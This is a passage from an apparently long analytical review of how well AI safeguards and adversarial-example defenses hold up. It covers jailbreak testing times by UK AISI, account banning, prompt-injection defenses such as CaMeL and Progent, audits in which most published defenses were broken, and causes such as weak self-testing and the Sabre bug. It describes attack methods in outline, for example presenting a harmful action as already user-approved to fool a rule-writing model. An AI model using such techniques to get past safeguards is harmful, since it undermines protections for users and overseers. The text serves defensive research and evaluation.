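This shows real progress, but the comparison covers only two models. It also mixes two kinds of work, since the tester looked up a publicly known technique for the first model and had to invent a new one for the second. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, Davies (2025) called the time needed a "pretty rough metric".

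Protection also varies a lot within and between products. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on their safeguards, so there is little reason to expect protection to improve just because models become more capable.

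Newer results mostly concern hacking. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. In July 2026, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and they didn't seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it learned about, but UK AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

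These times aren't directly comparable with the seven hours for biology, because the subject and the testers' access differed. For GPT-5.6, the testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning, see the exact policy it enforced, and learn immediately how it had classified each attempt. An ordinary attacker would have none of this help, so they would probably need longer.

OpenAI's measurements are harder to interpret. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one initially let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model completed 0%. But the second result came from a static test, in which OpenAI retried an attack it had just patched against.

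According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four outside firms found no jailbreak in the newer model that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI itself found new techniques for getting the model to help develop attacks on software, so the firms' results don't show that there was nothing to find. The card's section on safeguards lists no jailbreak test by UK AISI.

### When extra effort protects people

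Seven hours of expert work may be too much for someone with no relevant skills, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own testers. Partial success may also not be enough to complete a complex process. Sharma and colleagues describe a model where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6%. They offer this as an illustration rather than an estimate, and a real attacker might retry a failed step or find the missing information elsewhere.

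But only the first attacker has to do the work of finding a jailbreak. Once someone posts it online, a novice can copy it in minutes, as UK AISI's tester did with the weaker of the two models. The protection lasts only if jailbreaks stay private or companies fix them quickly. A company can update a model that runs on its own servers, but not the copies people have downloaded of an open-weight model, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards from those copies anyway.

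A government or a well-funded criminal group can easily pay for a few days of computing or a week of an expert's time. The safeguards measured so far don't provide security against these attackers, so Nasr and colleagues are right in this case. OpenAI can't dismiss such attackers as unrealistic, because it says it assesses GPT-6 Astra's hacking risks from well-resourced groups as well as smaller ones.

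A bounty program expects participants to send forbidden requests, but a public service can detect such requests and close the accounts that send them. If it closed each account after 200 suspicious queries, attackers would use up about a thousand accounts for each serious vulnerability they found, at the final Anthropic system's rate of one per 198,000 queries. Closing accounts may do more to stop attackers than making the classifier slightly more accurate.

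Attackers can respond by opening new accounts, spreading their requests across them, or practicing on another model first. OpenAI's threat model includes people who split a harmful project across several sessions and accounts. Attacks can also succeed in few attempts. The successful searches by Nasr and colleagues typically took fewer than 50 queries on Gemini, too few to trigger a ban in the example above.

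Bans also depend on noticing the attack. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the dangerous hacking ones. Monitoring mostly catches attackers during their failed attempts, because a successful jailbreak is usually one the monitor missed. OpenAI describes how it suspends and bans accounts, but its system cards don't give the share of attackers this stops. UK AISI's tests can't measure that share when OpenAI has turned enforcement off, as it did for parts of an earlier round of testing so that UK AISI could examine individual safeguards separately.

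Effort is therefore a reasonable measure of protection against unskilled attackers whom the company can detect, as long as the claim states whose effort it measures and what access they have. A faster expert could refute the claim that "an expert with ordinary access needs at least 20 hours." But "nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" only reports the result of one test, so it would stay true even if someone found one the next day.

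Safeguards don't have to be fully secure for UK AISI's argument about delay to hold. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually be available in models without good safeguards. Protecting the leading models gives governments and others time to prepare before that happens. This is a sensible reason to invest in safeguards, but the delay has to last months or years, and the fact that a jailbreak took seven hours to find doesn't by itself show that a safeguard can provide that.

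### Limiting what an agent can do

Banning accounts does much less against prompt injection, because someone who hides instructions in an email doesn't need an account with the AI company. The attacker can also send many emails. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

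Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on the model to detect attacks. They assume it will sometimes follow malicious instructions, so they use ordinary software outside the model to limit what it can do.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, keeps untrusted text out of the agent's plan and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize today's email and send the summary to her manager. The plan fixes the recipient before the agent opens any messages. A malicious email could distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent send files to a stranger, because the software checks each action before it runs.

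Progent, also from 2025, checks each use of a tool against a set of rules. For example, a rule might let an agent pay a particular bill but not transfer money to anyone else. The check is fixed and doesn't use a language model, so persuasive wording can't get past it. But a language model writes the rules and may loosen them as the agent learns more about its task, so an attacker can try to influence that model.

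CaMeL and Progent both did well in their developers' tests on AgentDojo, the same set of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues used. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. These tests were static, but Progent's developers also tried adaptive attacks on the model that writes the rules and reported that about 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded.

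In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of adaptive test on Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already approved, to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it. The table shows averages over three runs of the experiment.

| Simulated setting | Attack success, no defense | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
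|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The low success rate of the adaptive attack is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack without improving it by search. On average, this attack succeeded less often than the static one, perhaps because making the instruction sound harmless to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it. The office tasks don't test Progent's protection, because the small model ignored the injected instructions even without a defense. Narisetty and colleagues also work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, though they are open about these limits. They didn't try an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit, which would be a harder test.

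Progent's protection reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% against the static attack and 26% against the adaptive one. In the Slack setting, the share fell from 47.5% to about 20%. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. A stronger model might write better rules and reduce these losses, but this experiment can't show that. CaMeL reportedly had smaller drawbacks, completing seven percentage points fewer tasks and requiring the model to process nearly three times as much text.

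Neither system prevents every kind of harm. CaMeL's developers did not try to stop attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as a false summary. They also found that private information could leak indirectly, for example through whether an error occurs. Some tasks also require an agent to act on what it reads, such as adding a meeting to a calendar when an email proposes one. CaMeL asks the user for approval in these cases, but people who receive many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

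## What share of defenses survived

No study appears to have tracked which published defenses later broke. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) came closest for images in *AutoAdvExBench*, which collected a large set of real defenses to test how well AI agents could attack them. They started with 612,495 papers posted online over ten years and used software to narrow these to 1,652 that might propose a defense against adversarial examples. They then picked out by hand 211 that certainly did, came with code and differed from one another. By comparison, they count a little over thirty published defenses that later researchers showed to be ineffective.

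Abad and colleagues released a spreadsheet of the datasets, attacks and assumptions in 183 backdoor defense papers. It doesn't record whether anyone later broke each defense, so the best estimate of the share that survived has to come from pooling the re-tests.

### Pooling the re-tests

Five audits re-tested a total of 52 defenses with adaptive attacks and defeated 50 of them. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they tested in 2017, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports success against seven of nine defenses in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defenses they tested in 2020. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues defeated all eight they tested, and Nasr and colleagues defeated all twelve.

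The 52 defenses include two duplicates, because both 2025 audits attacked Protect AI's detector and prompt sandwiching. That leaves 50 different defenses, of which 48 (96%) failed at least partly. Zhan and colleagues also tested plain markers around outside text, which resemble spotlighting. Counting the markers and spotlighting as one defense gives 47 of 49, also 96%.

These totals mix complete failures with partial ones, and later papers sometimes drop the distinction. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for instance, describes all seven of the 2018 defenses as circumvented, although one of them kept 55% accuracy. A simple formula helps to separate the grades:

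*r* = (*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

Here *c* is the accuracy under attack reported in the defense's paper, *a* is the accuracy in the re-test, and *b* is the accuracy of the same model without the defense. *r* is the share of the claimed protection that remains. It is reasonable to call a defense broken if *r* is below 0.2, weakened if it is from 0.2 to 0.9, and standing if it is above 0.9.

Mixup inference, for example, had a reported accuracy of about 57%, which fell to 43.9% when retested. The model had 42.5% without the defense, so *r* is 0.1 and the defense counts as broken. The generative version of asymmetrical adversarial training fell from a reported 55% to 37%, which gives an *r* of 0.67 if an undefended model would have had zero accuracy. PixelDefend fell from a reported 46% to 9%, so it only just counts as broken. For prompt injection, the share of attacks blocked can replace accuracy.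 PIGuard blocked every static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 29% of the search attacks, so it counts as weakened.

The table also includes three smaller sets of re-tests from research on poisoning and backdoors. Koh and colleagues re-tested five data filters, Fang and colleagues three combining rules, and Qi and colleagues four backdoor defenses. The table leaves out tests that gave attackers more than the original experiments did, such as long conversations with human testers or the chance to retrain the model.

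| Attack type | Re-tested | Broken | Weakened | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (including one speech defense) | 32 | 26 | 4 | 2 |
| Poisoning | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Backdoor | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 53 | 7 | 2 |

Some of these grades are debatable. Two of the 2017 detectors count as weakened because they helped on simple datasets, and three others count as broken although they added a little robustness. The grades for Zhan and colleagues' defenses are the least certain, because there is no figure for the optimized attacks on undefended agents, which leaves *b* unknown, and several of the defenses were general ideas with no published figure to use as *c*.

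The jailbreak row contains only two defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, so it says almost nothing about jailbreak defenses in general.

A newer benchmark suggests that some prompt-injection defenses do better. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same small adaptive attack on ten defenses. In each of six rounds, a language model wrote one new injection and received only its success rate as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defense and 7.7% of the time against Progent. CaMeL did best overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's ordinary performance the most.

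That attack is too weak to justify grading a defense as "standing". Against PIGuard, it succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the longer search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the benchmark's authors also helped create three of the ten defenses, though not Progent or CaMeL. Counting Progent and CaMeL as standing would raise the survivors from 2 of 62 to 4 of 64, or 6%.

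### Why 96% is not the failure rate of all defenses

None of the five audits picked its targets at random, so the failure rate among re-tested defenses can't be taken as the overall rate. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that fix an agent's plan in advance, which their attacks mostly couldn't have beaten. The 2018 audit of one conference's defenses left out two certified defenses and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Including those three lowers the share known to have failed from 78% (7 of 9) to 58% (7 of 12).

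The share of defenses that survived also depends on whether one counts papers or ideas. When two defenses shared an idea, Tramèr and colleagues tested only one. Carlini and colleagues likewise kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would probably work on the rest. This avoids repeated work, but adversarial training is also the method that held up in 2018, so a count of papers would include many more of its variants and probably more survivors.

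Researchers also have more reason to publish a successful attack than a failed one. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that showing one new way for a system to fail is often enough for a paper, while a defense has to withstand every attack reviewers can think of. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers at security conferences, the ratio was 2.1 to 1. These figures don't show how many failed attacks researchers never wrote up.

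A hypothetical example shows how much selective testing and publication could distort the failure rate. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defenses would survive a serious attack. Researchers favor defenses that look weak, so they attack 40 of the 500 weak ones and 10 of the 500 sound ones. They break all 40 weak defenses and none of the sound ones, then publish 36 of the 40 successful attacks and 2 of the 10 failed ones. Readers see 36 breaks in 38 attempts, a failure rate of about 95%, when the true rate is 50%.

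The bias is probably smaller than that, at least for the older image defenses. The 2017 and 2018 audits covered nearly all the defenses in their categories, and 17 of the 19 failed at least partly. Tramèr and colleagues chose their targets by hand, but they reported on every defense they initially selected. It is fair to conclude that most uncertified image defenses from 2017 and 2018 didn't work as claimed. The evidence supports much weaker conclusions about later defenses or other types of attack.

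The lack of a published attack doesn't suggest that a defense is sound. According to Carlini and colleagues, academics typically don't regard breaking a single image defense as a research contribution, so published attacks tend to cover many defenses at once. Some researchers have probably broken defenses in an afternoon and never published the attacks.

### How little the re-tests rule out

All twelve defenses in the largest 2025 audit failed. If they were a random sample of all defenses, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 22% of defenses would survive such attacks. This is because, if a share *p* of all defenses could survive, the chance of drawing twelve that all fail would be (1 − *p*)¹², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 22%.

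Without random selection, that calculation doesn't apply, and the only safe approach is to allow for every possible result among the untested defenses. If researchers have re-tested *n* of *N* defenses and *s* of those survived, the overall share of survivors lies between

*s*/*N* and (*s* + *N* − *n*)/*N*

Suppose researchers had attacked 20 of the 183 backdoor defenses and broken them all. The other 163 could all be weak or all be sound, so the overall survival rate could be anywhere from 0% to 89%. Similarly, even if thirty known failures all belonged to the 211 image defenses that Carlini and colleagues confirmed, up to 86% of the 211 could still be sound.

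These extremes are unlikely, because the same mistakes appear in paper after paper. But attacking more hand-picked targets would narrow the range very slowly. To show that fewer than 20% of the 183 backdoor defenses survive, researchers would have to break 147 of them. If they instead attacked a random sample of twelve and broke them all, they could draw nearly the same conclusion, with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

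### If partial protection counts

The share also depends on what counts as surviving. The next table applies increasingly loose definitions to the same 62 defenses, starting with the strictest.

| What counts as surviving | Defenses this adds | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| The claim held almost in full | Two forms of adversarial training | 2 (3%) |
| A clear part of the protection remained | The seven graded as weakened | 9 (15%) |
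| A little protection remained, or it remained on only one model | Three detectors from 2017, spotlighting and Model Armor | 14 (23%) |
| Attackers needed many more attempts | MELON | At least 15 (24%) |

Spotlighting and Model Armor count in the third row because they stopped some of the search attacks on GPT-5 Mini, but few of those on Gemini 2.5 Pro. MELON counts in the last row because contestants attacking one version of Gemini needed far more attempts to get past it. The last figure is a minimum, since most of the audits didn't measure how much extra work a defense made for attackers. The image audits in particular were designed to test whether an attack was possible, not how much work it took.

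Most of the papers behind these defenses reported that nearly all attacks failed, and the strict definition is the right one for judging that claim. A company that wants to discourage casual attackers could reasonably use one of the looser definitions.

A defense that survives under the strict definition may still not be good enough to use. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* names adversarial training and randomized smoothing as the methods that withstand adaptive tests, but says that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and that no current defense satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

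### A study that would answer the question

Large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). A similar project for AI safety could pick about 60 published defenses at random and attack each one seriously.

The organizers would need a list of eligible papers for each type of attack. They could start with the 183 backdoor papers and the 1,652 candidate image papers, though someone would have to remove the image papers that don't propose a defense. They would also need to build lists for poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A computer would then draw the sample before anyone looked at which defenses seemed weak.

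With 60 defenses, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/60)

With a sample of 60 defenses, the margin of error is 13 percentage points either way if half survive, and 8 points if 10% do. If none survived, the overall share would be below 5%, with 95% confidence. Sixty defenses are too few to compare the five types of attack, however. With 12 defenses per type, the margin for a single type could reach 28 points. Reducing it to 13 points for all five would take 300 defenses.

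Defenses that won't run may be the hardest practical problem. Carlini and colleagues spent a few hours on each of the 211 image papers they examined and got the code from only 46 to work, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. At that rate, only 13 of the 60 defenses would run. If 3 of those survived, the overall share could be anywhere from 5% to 83%, depending on how many of the other 47 would survive. Replacing those 47 with defenses that do run would hide the problem, because defenses with well-maintained code may also have been tested more carefully. The organizers should pay people to repair old code and ask the original authors for their trained models. Any defense that still doesn't run should stay in the total as unknown.

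Every defense should get the same attack budget of expert time, computing and queries. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents one attack on an image defense keystroke by keystroke. The attack took two and a half hours from first looking at the code to the final break, which the paper describes as not unusual. Forty hours per defense would therefore be generous for image defenses. The total would be 2,400 hours, or about 60 weeks of full-time work for one person. Defenses for language models might need more computing and some human testers.

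The budget also has to specify which AI models the attackers may use. In early 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested cut accuracy to less than half its normal level on 11 of 51 image defense implementations. Human experts had defeated nearly every image defense they audited, so this low success rate mostly reflects the agent's limits. AI attackers have improved since. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes groups of agents that share notes while searching for injections, and suggests that highly capable models are especially good at this. Results should also be dated, because a defense that withstands attackers using 2026 models might fall in the same number of hours to attackers using 2028 models.

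Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good attacks. Ma and colleagues gave five attack methods the same number of tries against DataFilter, a filter for prompt injections. Their own method succeeded 33.4% of the time, and the best of the others 5.7%. The organizers could measure their attackers' skill by secretly adding some new defenses with planted flaws. If the attackers broke 18 of 20 of these, they would probably miss about a tenth of the weak defenses in the real sample. Breaking 45 of the 60 real defenses would then suggest that about 50 were weak, as long as the planted flaws were about as hard to find as real ones.

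**Blind grading.** The organizers should pay attackers the same whether or not they succeed, and have other people grade the results. The graders would see the original claim, the threat model and the attack results, but not the names of the defense, its authors or the attackers. For images, the formula for *r* would settle most cases if the organizers fixed the cutoffs in advance and also attacked each model without its defense. Jailbreaks need more judgment, and more AI graders might not help much. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. At least two people should therefore separately grade a random share of the jailbreak answers, and the organizers should publish how often those graders disagree.

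## Why the authors' own tests missed the failures

Almost all of the 62 retested defenses had looked strong in their authors' own tests. Researchers who break a defense usually explain how their attack works but only sometimes explain where the original test went wrong, so sorting the failures by cause takes some judgment. Six causes account for most of the failures, and more than one can apply to the same defense.

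### Six causes

The simplest cause is testing only with static attacks. For example, the backdoor defense SPECTRE and the prompt-injection defense MetaSecAlign resisted older attacks but not new ones.

Other authors attacked their own defenses too weakly. The developers of *k*-winners-take-all and of the random resizing defense did not use the averaging that later defeated their defenses. More computation doesn't always help, because an attack searches for an input that gives a high loss, and even a perfect search can fail if a high loss doesn't mean the model is fooled. Tramèr and colleagues link this problem to five of the thirteen defenses they retested in 2020.

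Some defenses depend on a secret that an attacker can work out. AI-Guardian, presented at a leading security conference in 2023, stamps a secret pattern over part of each picture. The model is trained to mislabel stamped pictures according to a secret code, which the server then reverses. Its developers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to learn the secrets. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) recovered all of them using only access that the original threat model allowed. On MNIST, 785 queries revealed which pixels the pattern covers. The attack cut the defense's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%, and AI-Guardian's developers acknowledged that it works.

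Small datasets and models can also make a defense look stronger than it is. One 2017 detector, for example, relied on the black borders of MNIST digits. Results also depend on the choice of network. When Abad and colleagues ran a backdoor defense called Trap and Replace on CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded about 7% of the time on one network design and 51% on another. Researchers often overlook such differences. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 34 at least partly extended their conclusions to models they hadn't tested, or probably did.

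Automated graders are a fifth cause. According to Rando and colleagues, early jailbreak studies judged answers only by searching them for certain strings of text. Most recorded grading errors, such as those in Anthropic's 2025 bounty program and the attack on StruQ, exaggerate an attack's success. A grader can also miss successful attacks, which makes a defense look better than it is, but none of the researchers who retested defenses attributed a false claim mainly to such misses.

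The sixth cause is mistakes in code or measurement. The best-documented coding error is in Sabre, an image defense discussed below. Measurements can also mislead when researchers don't record exactly which model they tested. Evertz and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on each of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 4.6% succeeded on the first version and 16.1% on the second. If a researcher tested a useless defense on the first version and used the undefended second version as the baseline, the defense would appear to stop 71% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

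Tests of image defenses most often missed failures because they used static attacks, which were the norm in 2017, or adaptive attacks that were too weak, which was the usual problem by 2020. In backdoor research, a large minority of the papers Abad and colleagues surveyed didn't consider an adaptive attacker at all. Nasr and colleagues describe the same habits in research on language models, but nobody appears to have measured how common they are there.

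Small datasets are at least as widespread in backdoor research. It is harder to show that they caused a particular failure, though, because a defense that fails on large photographs may be weak on small ones too. The evidence on secrets, graders and coding errors consists of individual cases. Coding errors may be more common than they appear, because someone has to read the code to find them.

### The Sabre case

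*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that filters adversarial noise out of a picture and reconstructs the original. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had earlier accepted AI-Guardian, accepted the paper for 2024.

*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) pointed out that Diallo and Patras's own figures showed something was wrong. They reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This attacker can turn every digit into the same gray square, because every possible pixel value is within 0.5 of middle gray. Whatever label the classifier gives that square will be right for only about 10% of the digits.

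The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%). Carlini says that Diallo and Patras explained this by saying their defense had removed noise from the pictures, which made them easier to classify. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the pictures unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

The original tests missed Sabre's failure because the code that ran the attack had a bug. It replaced the filtering step's gradient with an approximation, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had used against thermometer encoding. Here the approximation was a mistake and made the attack much weaker. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini reports that removing it, a one-line change, reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0%.

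Diallo and Patras replied that their released code was incomplete, and published a new version. It included an extra step, not mentioned in their paper, that rounds values in the picture. They said they left it out because it wasn't fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini objected that if the defense needs this step to work, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the step can't explain why the original version failed.

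Rounding blocks the gradient, so an attack on the new version did need the approximation, but this time the code didn't include it. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defense a second time.

Diallo and Patras then said the defense needed another change to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but got neither the code nor a description of the change. He published his account in early May 2024. Later that month, Diallo and Patras sent a third version, which changed about 300 lines, and Carlini broke it by disabling one of those lines.

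Most of this account comes from Carlini, who was a party to the dispute. But he published the first two one-line changes, so others can check them, and the argument about gray squares doesn't depend on any code.

### How common such mistakes are

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem, and in 73% the model had learned from information it wouldn't have in practice, such as test data. More than half had an inappropriate threat model. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and agreed closely.

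One of their experiments shows how much a pitfall can matter. They trained Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when those also came from Google's store. A link to Google's store was one of the features Drebin relied on most to recognize harmless apps, so it had partly learned where apps came from rather than what they did. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because most of the apps were harmless, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

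These 30 papers use machine learning for security tasks such as finding malware and don't propose defenses for AI models. Arp and colleagues also chose them as representative examples rather than at random. The result therefore shows that serious mistakes get through review at the best security conferences, but not how many defense papers contain them.

Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views, and 49 replied. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and they named 2.8 on average. Those who replied may have been more willing than others to admit mistakes, but their answers are still better evidence than an outsider's opinion.

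Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and found at least one of nine pitfalls in each. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them. The total overstates the problem, because 62 of the papers were counted at least partly for not specifying all their models precisely, which makes a study hard to repeat but doesn't make its results wrong. A more worrying pitfall is that in 47 papers the model had, or probably had, trained on test data or on other data it wouldn't have in practice. The nine pitfalls don't include weak attacks, so the review can't show how often researchers tested defenses too gently.

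### Publication incentives

Authors choose the attacks used to test their own defenses, and someone who has spent months on a defense has little reason to keep looking for a better attack once the first few fail. The 2020 retest gives this some support, because Tramèr and colleagues needed only simple, well-known techniques that the authors could have used. But authors who tried hard but had little practice at attacking could have missed the same failures. Carlini guesses that people don't realize how difficult the problem is.

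According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers can publish a paper on a new defense but usually can't publish one that only breaks a single existing defense. This is the judgment of five experienced attackers, and it fits their examples, since the best-known attack papers each break between eight and thirteen defenses. When Carlini attacked a single defense, AI-Guardian, he presented the work as a test of whether GPT-4 could help with research. After breaking another, Sabre, he offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next such defense from a top security conference before he does.

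Zhang may also be right that AI security rewards attacks more than defenses. A new attack on many systems is easy to publish, while a careful check of one published defense may bring little recognition.

Reviewers have several papers to read and rarely have time to attack a defense themselves. Carlini and colleagues couldn't run most of the code they tried for their benchmark even after a few hours' work, though some of it may have run when the papers were first reviewed. There appears to be no survey of how often reviewers try to attack the defenses they review.

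The reviewers of Sabre and AI-Guardian could have found problems without running any code. For example, AI-Guardian claims that an attacker who replaces the central 90% of a picture would succeed less than 15% of the time, although almost all of an MNIST digit lies in that area. Carlini concludes that the reviewers were either unable to review the papers properly or too overworked to do it. That is his opinion, and two papers are too few to show how well a conference reviews in general.

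There is even less evidence on corrections. Nearly all the groups whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke accepted the results in private, but readers of the original papers won't know this unless the authors or the publisher add a correction. Getting one can be difficult. In the Sabre dispute, even the program chairs couldn't obtain the missing details. It is plausible that authors seldom correct broken papers, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

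### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that even careful researchers now face a more difficult task than those who worked on image classifiers, because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

It is easy to recognize when an image classifier gives a wrong label, but people disagree about which of a language model's answers are harmful. It is also unclear which attacks should count. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text but gives the user no new information. Some researchers also let attackers retrain the model. This would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain it can make it inaccurate.

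These problems are harder to solve partly because good attacks are harder to find. Gradients are less useful for finding attacks on text than on images. No formula measures harm, so programs such as GCG instead try to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. Human testers still outperformed automated attacks when Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025, so a developer couldn't rely on a program to find the worst case.

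Evaluation is harder because companies update their models without announcing it, so two researchers may test different systems under the same name. Measuring the effect of poisoned training data properly is also expensive, because researchers need to train the same model with and without the poison, and a single training run for a large model can cost millions of dollars.

Rando and colleagues also present opposing views. Some researchers think the field looks harder only because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones. Others think jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain answers in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so even this simpler goal is hard to specify. They accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but see little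 progress against the strongest ones.

Their argument is convincing for jailbreaks but doesn't explain most of the failures so far. Image researchers had clear goals, exact limits and good automated attacks, yet nearly all of their retested defenses still fell short. Prompt injections are often easy to score too, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge. In both areas, authors missed the failures mainly because they tested their defenses with weak attacks. Better definitions would make jailbreak research easier to judge, but they wouldn't make authors use stronger attacks on their own defenses.

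### What defense authors can say in reply

Most of the broken defenses failed against attackers no more powerful than the original papers allowed. Tramèr and colleagues tested each defense under the threat model for which its authors had claimed robustness, and Carlini did the same with AI-Guardian. Some retests do give the attacker more power, as when Tan and Shokri let the attacker control the training process, and defense authors can reasonably object to those.

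Authors can also argue that an imperfect defense still stops ordinary attackers. Rando and colleagues concede that this is true of companies' layered safeguards, and Tramèr and colleagues say some of the techniques they defeated may have merit. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, MELON made successful attacks on one model much rarer.

Authors who claim only that their defense stops ordinary users still need to test that claim, and old attacks are a poor substitute for what ordinary users try. SmoothLLM, for example, stopped most attacks that used gibberish strings but did little against the jailbreaks that people post online. A better test would measure how long people with ordinary skills take to get past the defense.

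Retesters make mistakes too. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) corrects Athalye and colleagues' 2018 retest of a defense that randomly switches off parts of a network. They had rebuilt the defense incorrectly, which made it weaker than the original. Their attack doesn't work on the correct version, but a different attack does.

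## 2019 to 2026: standardized threat models and minimum tests

Authors who test their own defenses also choose the attacks, and many have chosen weak ones. A shared standard limits that choice by fixing the threat model, the attack or the scoring for everyone. Researchers working on image models began building such standards in 2019, and several groups have since tried to do the same for language models.

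### The 2019 checklist

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues give a checklist of common mistakes. They included each item because they knew of several broken defenses whose flaws that check would have revealed.

Some of the most useful items check whether the attack is working. As the attacker is allowed to change the picture more, accuracy should fall until it is no better than guessing. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and an attack that uses the gradient should beat one that doesn't. There should be very few pictures on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. Authors can also try a new attack on a defense that others have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure on the new defense is little evidence that the new defense works.

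Thermometer encoding, which predates the guidelines, fails one of these checks because a black-box attack did more damage than the white-box one. Sabre fails another because its reported accuracy was far above guessing even when the attacker could turn every digit gray. Sabre appeared five years after the guidelines, but neither its authors nor its reviewers had to use the checklist.

Carlini and colleagues warned against following the list mindlessly, because a worthless defense could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses at the time, didn't satisfy them all. They also asked authors to release their code and trained models. For the 2018 retest, Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

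### AutoAttack

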